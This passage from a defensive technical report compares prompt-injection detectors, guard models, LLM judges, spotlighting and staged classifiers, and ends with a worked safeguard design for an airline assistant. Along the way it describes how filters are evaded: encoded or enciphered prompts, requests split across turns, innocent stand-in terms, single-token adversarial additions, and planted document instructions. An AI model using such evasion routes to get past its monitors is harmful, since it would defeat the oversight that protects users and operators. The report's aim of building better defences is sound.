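*WAInjectBench* (2025) tested five prompt-injection detectors on text that web agents read. It compared the best single detector with a majority vote and with a rule that blocked a text if any of the five flagged it.

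| | Attacks caught, of 991 | Harmless texts flagged, of 2,707 |
|---|---|---|
| Best single detector | 274 | 3 |
| Any of the five | 305 | 46 |
| Majority of the five | 58 | 0 |

Using all five detectors caught 31 more attacks but also raised 43 more false alarms. The combined total of 46 false alarms equals the sum of the detectors' individual counts, so no harmless text set off more than one of them. In the service imagined earlier, with 1,000 attacks in a million requests, the same rates would catch 31 more attacks and raise about 15,900 more false alarms. The majority vote removed the false alarms but missed nearly four fifths of the attacks that the best detector caught on its own.

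In Zhang and colleagues' test, the DeBERTa classifier that caught every "tool" attack also flagged a third of the harmless inputs. A system that blocked every input flagged by either DeBERTa or GPT-4o would block at least as many harmless inputs, however accurate GPT-4o was.

False refusals were even more common in Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack. They tested 100 harmless prompts on Vicuna and counted a false refusal whenever the user got no answer, whether a safeguard or the model was responsible.

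| | Success of Search A | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 74% | 8% |
| Guard model alone | 3% | 26% |
| All seven safeguards | 2% | 83% |

Adding six safeguards to the guard model more than tripled the false refusals. Attack success fell by one point, which could easily be chance. On a separate set of 400 harmless prompts chosen to provoke false refusals, the full stack refused 398.

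When each safeguard was tested separately, 60 of the harmless prompts triggered a refusal in at least one test, which would have predicted a false refusal rate of 60% for the complete stack. The stack refused those 60 and another 23 that no single safeguard had caused the model to refuse. This is probably because two of the safeguards change what the model receives, one by adding an instruction and the other by altering the prompt, and together they can produce refusals that neither produces alone.

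That effect wouldn't occur in a stack of filters that only pass or block the original text. The stack would refuse exactly those inputs that at least one filter flags or the model itself refuses. Running all the filters on the same texts and recording each verdict is enough to measure their joint miss rate and combined false positive rate.

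## How to choose and arrange layers

A service has to choose which layers to test before it can measure their joint miss rate. The evidence on each type of classifier can narrow that choice and help decide where to put each layer and which messages it should check.

### Which types complement each other

*Do Encoders Suffice?* (Jeon, Medler and colleagues, 2026) compares encoder classifiers, guard models and LLM judges on 42,899 model responses. Many of the prompts spread a harmful request over several turns. The false positive rates below are estimates from the published precision, recall and share of responses flagged.

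| Classifier | Harmful responses missed | Harmless responses flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller encoder (Ettin-150M) | 42% | about 2% |
| Larger encoder (Ettin-400M) | 15% | about 10% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 66% | about 2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 1% | about 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with instructions from the AILuminate benchmark | 21% | about 1% |

These rates are rough because the labels describe the prompts, and nobody labelled the responses. AILuminate also supplied part of the test, which may have helped the last judge. Still, the two judges made nearly opposite mistakes, so a buyer can predict little about which errors an LLM judge will make until somebody has chosen the model and written its instructions.

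The encoders read only the final exchange. When an attacker split a request into harmless-looking parts, the smaller encoder missed 51% of the harmful responses and the larger one missed 12%. Both encoders were trained on labels decided by majority vote among seven automated judges, so they may miss some of the same harmful content the judges miss. A buyer who pairs an encoder with an LLM judge should ask where the encoder's training labels came from.

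False alarms also depend on the subject of the text. In *COGNIT-Guard* (2026), an encoder without task-specific training flagged 85 of 238 legitimate legal and compliance questions, or 36%. *HoloAegis* (2026) reports that a classifier over embeddings scored only 0.62 out of 1 on XSTest, which mixes unsafe prompts with harmless ones that resemble them.

The pairing with the best evidence is rules plus an LLM judge. In *AgentTrust* (2026), rules classified only 48% of actions correctly when the danger lay mainly in an action's meaning, compared with 84% to 85% for four judges. On another collection, adding a judge to the rules cut the miss rate from 6.1% to 0.9% without raising the false positive rate of 2.1%. Yang tested the AgentTrust rules and used the same collection, so this isn't independent support for the low overlap Yang found.

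In the next table, "measured" means a study counted the errors, and "inferred" means the entry is a judgement based on how the classifier works or on related results.

| Type | Tends to miss | Tends to flag wrongly | Plausible complement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Wording that the list doesn't cover (measured) | Harmless text about security (measured) | LLM judge (measured on agent actions) |
| Encoder classifiers | Attacks unlike the training data (measured); harm spread over several turns (measured) | Questions about security or law (measured) | LLM judge that reads the whole conversation (inferred) |
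| Classifiers over embeddings | Harmful text that resembles harmless text (inferred) | Harmless text that resembles harmful text (inferred) | Guard model (measured on XSTest) |
| Guard models | Enciphered text and veiled wording (measured) | Misspelled or disguised harmless text, in some families (measured) | Prompt-attack detector, for attacks with no harmful content (inferred) |
| LLM judges | Cases that other LLM judges also miss (measured) | Varies with the model and its instructions (measured) | Rules (measured on agent actions) |

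The last column has the weakest evidence. Rules and judges are the only pair for which a study counted how many inputs got past both, and those inputs were agent actions, not chat messages. The other pairs are ideas to test. Input clean-up can help any of the five types handle invisible characters and look-alike letters, so it makes sense to put it first.

An attacker can practise on any guard model whose weights are public, which is a reason to pair it with a layer whose weights aren't. When Bassani and Sanchez used guard models' weights to search for weaknesses, adding a single token got harmful prompts past the models 44.5% of the time on average.

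### Amazon's advice on encoded text

Adding a second guard model is unlikely to help with ciphers, because most guard models can't read them. AWS's *Protect your generative AI applications against encoding-based attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* recommends letting encoded text through to the model and filtering the model's answer, rather than trying to decode every message first.

AWS gives two reasons. Checking for every combination would take a lot of computing, because attackers can put one encoding inside another or mix encoded and ordinary text. The check would also produce false alarms, because product codes, technical documents and computer code often look like encoded text. The second reason would apply to an airline's assistant, since customers regularly type booking references and ticket numbers.

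The advice works only if the output filter can read the answer. If the user asks for an encoded reply, the filter has as much trouble reading it as it would encoded input. AWS therefore adds a second layer, the Standard tier's prompt-attack filter, to block requests for encoded replies. Customers who want to go further can define encoded text as a denied topic and block it in both directions. That brings back the false alarms, so AWS suggests it only for high-security settings and recommends testing on legitimate text that looks encoded. AWS doesn't publish an error rate for any of the three measures.

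A filter can also fail to understand an answer written in ordinary words. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper from Anthropic, describes attacks in which the prompt sets up innocent substitutes for sensitive terms and the model uses them in its answer. A filter that receives only the answer cannot recover the meaning, so Anthropic used an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt. Such disguises also make the model less accurate. Two attacks that split up the request and disguised the answer cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74% to 49% in one case and 32% in the other.

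The output filters' low counts in Unit 42's cloud audit mostly reflect how rarely the model gave a harmful answer, so they are weak evidence against Amazon's advice. The filters missed 1 to 6 of 14 harmful answers, which is a better reason not to rely on an output filter alone. The audit doesn't settle how well Amazon's approach works on encoded prompts, because it didn't report results for them and came before the Standard tier.

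Filtering the answer also doesn't stop an assistant from taking harmful actions. If an encoded instruction in a document makes an assistant forward somebody's booking details, the details have been sent even if the answer is a harmless summary. An assistant with tools needs a check on each proposed action too.

### Spotlighting

Spotlighting makes outside text look different to the model, so the model is less likely to mistake a document's contents for instructions. It doesn't depend on a classifier recognising the attack. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes three versions, all developed at Microsoft. The developer can put markers around the document, put a marker between its words, or encode the whole document. In each version, the developer's instructions explain the marking and tell the model not to obey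 anything in the marked text.

Hines and colleagues tested these methods on 1,000 artificial documents containing instructions to ignore the task and reply with one keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents, markers at the start and end roughly halved the attack success rate. Markers between words cut it from about 50% to 3%, and encoding cut it to zero. Encoding made GPT-3.5 Turbo much worse at ordinary language tasks but didn't harm GPT-4's performance, so they recommend it only for highly capable models.

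Microsoft offers the Base64 encoding version as a preview feature of Prompt Shields. It is off by default and works only through the Chat Completions API. Microsoft doesn't charge for it directly, but Base64 turns every three bytes of text into four characters, and the customer pays for the extra tokens. Those tokens may also push a large document over the model's input limit. Occasionally the model's reply mentions the encoding when the user hasn't asked about it.

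Microsoft's announcement of the preview describes spotlighting partly as a detector that returns a list of suspicious passages. The documentation describes only the encoding and attributes detection to the document shield. A customer should therefore turn on both spotlighting and the document shield, rather than rely on spotlighting to report an attack.

The evidence for spotlighting is encouraging but thin. The tests used models from 2023 and simple attacks that didn't adapt to the defence, and Nasr and colleagues found this kind of test misleading for other defences. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that a version that inserts a marker every eight characters worked mainly by breaking up the tokens in the malicious instruction. This suggests that the model hadn't simply learned which text to trust, though the explanation may not apply to Base64.

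For an assistant that reads outside documents and runs on a capable model, spotlighting is probably worth testing alongside a detector. Developers who build their own version should run the detector before encoding the document, since most classifiers can't read encoded text.

### Cheap screening followed by a stronger classifier

Layers can run in parallel or in stages. In parallel, every classifier checks every message, and any of them can block it. In stages, a classifier that uses little compute checks every message and passes some to one that uses more, which decides whether to block them. This saves compute and removes false alarms, but the second stage can't catch an attack it never receives, so the first stage needs a low threshold for passing messages on.

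If the first classifier takes time c₁, the second takes c₂ and a share e of messages goes on to the second, the average time is

c₁ + e × c₂.

In the tests by Jeon and colleagues, the smaller encoder typically took about 16 milliseconds and Llama Guard 4 about 917. If the encoder checked every message and sent 5.5% of them on to Llama Guard 4, the average time per message would be roughly 66 milliseconds. If it sent on 43%, the average would rise to roughly 410.

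Anthropic's paper follows one system through four designs. All of them look for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Design | Computing cost, first design = 100 | Serious weaknesses found | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
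| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

In the final design, a probe reads the protected model's internal activity during every exchange. This adds almost no computation because the model has already done most of it. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to an external classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the outcome depended on a weighted average of the two scores. The probe's scores correlated less with the external classifier's than two external classifiers' scores did with each other, which may explain why the combination did better than either alone.

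The final design used about one fortieth as much computing as the single exchange classifier. Only part of the savings came from staging. When Anthropic first moved to two stages, computing fell by a factor of 5.4, but the updated second-stage classifier would have cut it by a factor of three on its own.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares the final design's 0.05% refusal rate with 0.38% for an earlier published system, but its own test of the older design gave 0.073%. The 0.05% also includes any real attacks that were refused, so it isn't strictly a false positive rate. The security gain is much less certain than the cost savings, because one weakness in 198,000 attempts is consistent with a true rate more than five times as high, which would make the final design no better than the first.

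Most companies can't copy the probe, because customers can't access a hosted model's internal activity. They can put a small encoder first instead, but a broader policy will probably send more traffic to the second stage. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) tested an encoder followed by a guard model with 8 billion parameters on general moderation. The encoder alone had an F1 score of 66% on prompts. Sending 43% of prompts to the guard model raised the score to 77%, and sending 62% raised it to 81%.

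A service also has to choose which messages to pass to the next layer. Passing on only those with middling scores can miss errors, because classifiers are often confidently wrong. In one training run by Shire and Kim, DeBERTa-v3 gave only about 5% of the harmless look-alikes a score between 0.1 and 0.9, so a second check on those would have corrected few of the false alarms. The classifier in *HoloAegis* improved from 0.62 to 0.94 on XSTest when a guard model took the uncertain cases, but those were 96% of all cases, so a service might as well run the guard model on everything.

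### A worked example

Suppose the airline assistant from the start of the report now receives 20,000 messages a day. It looks up passages in the airline's documents, reads emails that passengers forward, and can change bookings and issue refunds. A reasonable first arrangement would be:

| What to check | Layer | If it raises a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger's message | Content moderation classifier and prompt-attack detector | An LLM judge decides |
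| Documents and forwarded emails | Document-attack detector, followed by spotlighting | Leave the passage out |
| Proposed booking change or refund | Rules and an LLM judge | A member of staff decides |
| Answer | Content moderation classifier that also reads the passenger's message | Send a stock refusal |

The content classifiers should receive the message without the retrieved documents, which need a separate check for planted instructions. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, adding harmless documents sometimes changed a guardrail's verdict on a harmful prompt, and on average 72% of those changes turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. Much of this effect appeared with just one document.

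**The false-positive budget.** Suppose staff can take over up to 40 wrongly stopped conversations a day, or 0.2% of messages. If each of the four rows in the table is limited to an equal share of 10 a day, or 0.05%, the total can't exceed 40.

An off-the-shelf threshold could produce many times the 10 false alarms allowed each day. Shire and Kim's DeBERTa-v3 flagged 1.2% of ordinary harmless texts, which would be about 240 messages a day here. They calculate that if one text in a thousand were an attack, only 7% of its flags would be correct. The detector should therefore refer flagged messages to the judge instead of blocking them. To stay within the limit, the judge would have to clear at least 230 of the 240 messages, or 96%. The content classifier's false alarms would also count toward the 10.

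A limit of 0.05% per message is harder to meet for documents. If each question brings up five passages, the detector can flag no more than about one harmless passage in 10,000. The airline can avoid most of this problem by scanning its own documents once, when staff upload them, and having a person review the flags, so that only forwarded emails need checking during the conversation. The airline should also test the detector on passages in the format the assistant uses. DeBERTa-v3 flagged 81% of harmless look-alikes when Shire and Kim put them into formats such as JSON, which software tools often return, or surrounded them with other text.

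**Logging before blocking.** The airline should first run the filters for a couple of weeks without letting them block anything. Microsoft, Amazon and Google all have a setting for this, and Anthropic did the same with its final design for a month. Two weeks would cover 280,000 messages, and staff would have about 560 false alarms to review if the filters stayed within their false-alarm budget. Staff also need to read a sample of unflagged messages to find attacks the filters missed. The refund and booking tools should stay off during this period because nothing will be blocking attacks.

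**Testing the whole system.** The airline then needs to add known attacks to a copy of its own traffic and record every layer's verdict on each one, including layers that would not normally receive it. Even if none of 300 attacks gets through, the layers together could still miss about 1% of attacks of that kind. Spotlighting must be on during the test because it changes what the model reads and could affect its answers. Some testers should also have several days to revise an attack each time it is blocked.

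**Retesting after updates.** Silent updates like Perspective's also affect LLM judges. Yang requested a Claude Opus model by a general name and received a different version in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those, the only sign of the change was a field in the response that named the version. The airline should log that field where a provider supplies it, request a fixed version where possible, and rerun a control set weekly.

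The control set needs harmless texts as well as attacks. In Yang's tests, one version of Claude Sonnet missed far fewer harmful actions than another, but it wrongly flagged 76 of 379 harmless ones, compared with 4 for the other version. An airline that checked only for missed attacks would have preferred the stricter version and learned only later that staff had to review a fifth of its harmless actions.

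In case every filter fails, the airline should set the assistant's permissions as though an attacker already controlled it. In its announcement of spotlighting, Microsoft cites the consultancy PwC's recommendation of "least privilege", which means giving software only the access it needs. The assistant could open only the signed-in passenger's booking, email only the address on that booking, and pay refunds only to the original card. Refunds above a fixed amount would need a member of staff, and a daily limit on the total would stop an attacker from splitting a large refund into many small ones. Ordinary program code should enforce these limits outside the model, where no wording in a message or document can change them.
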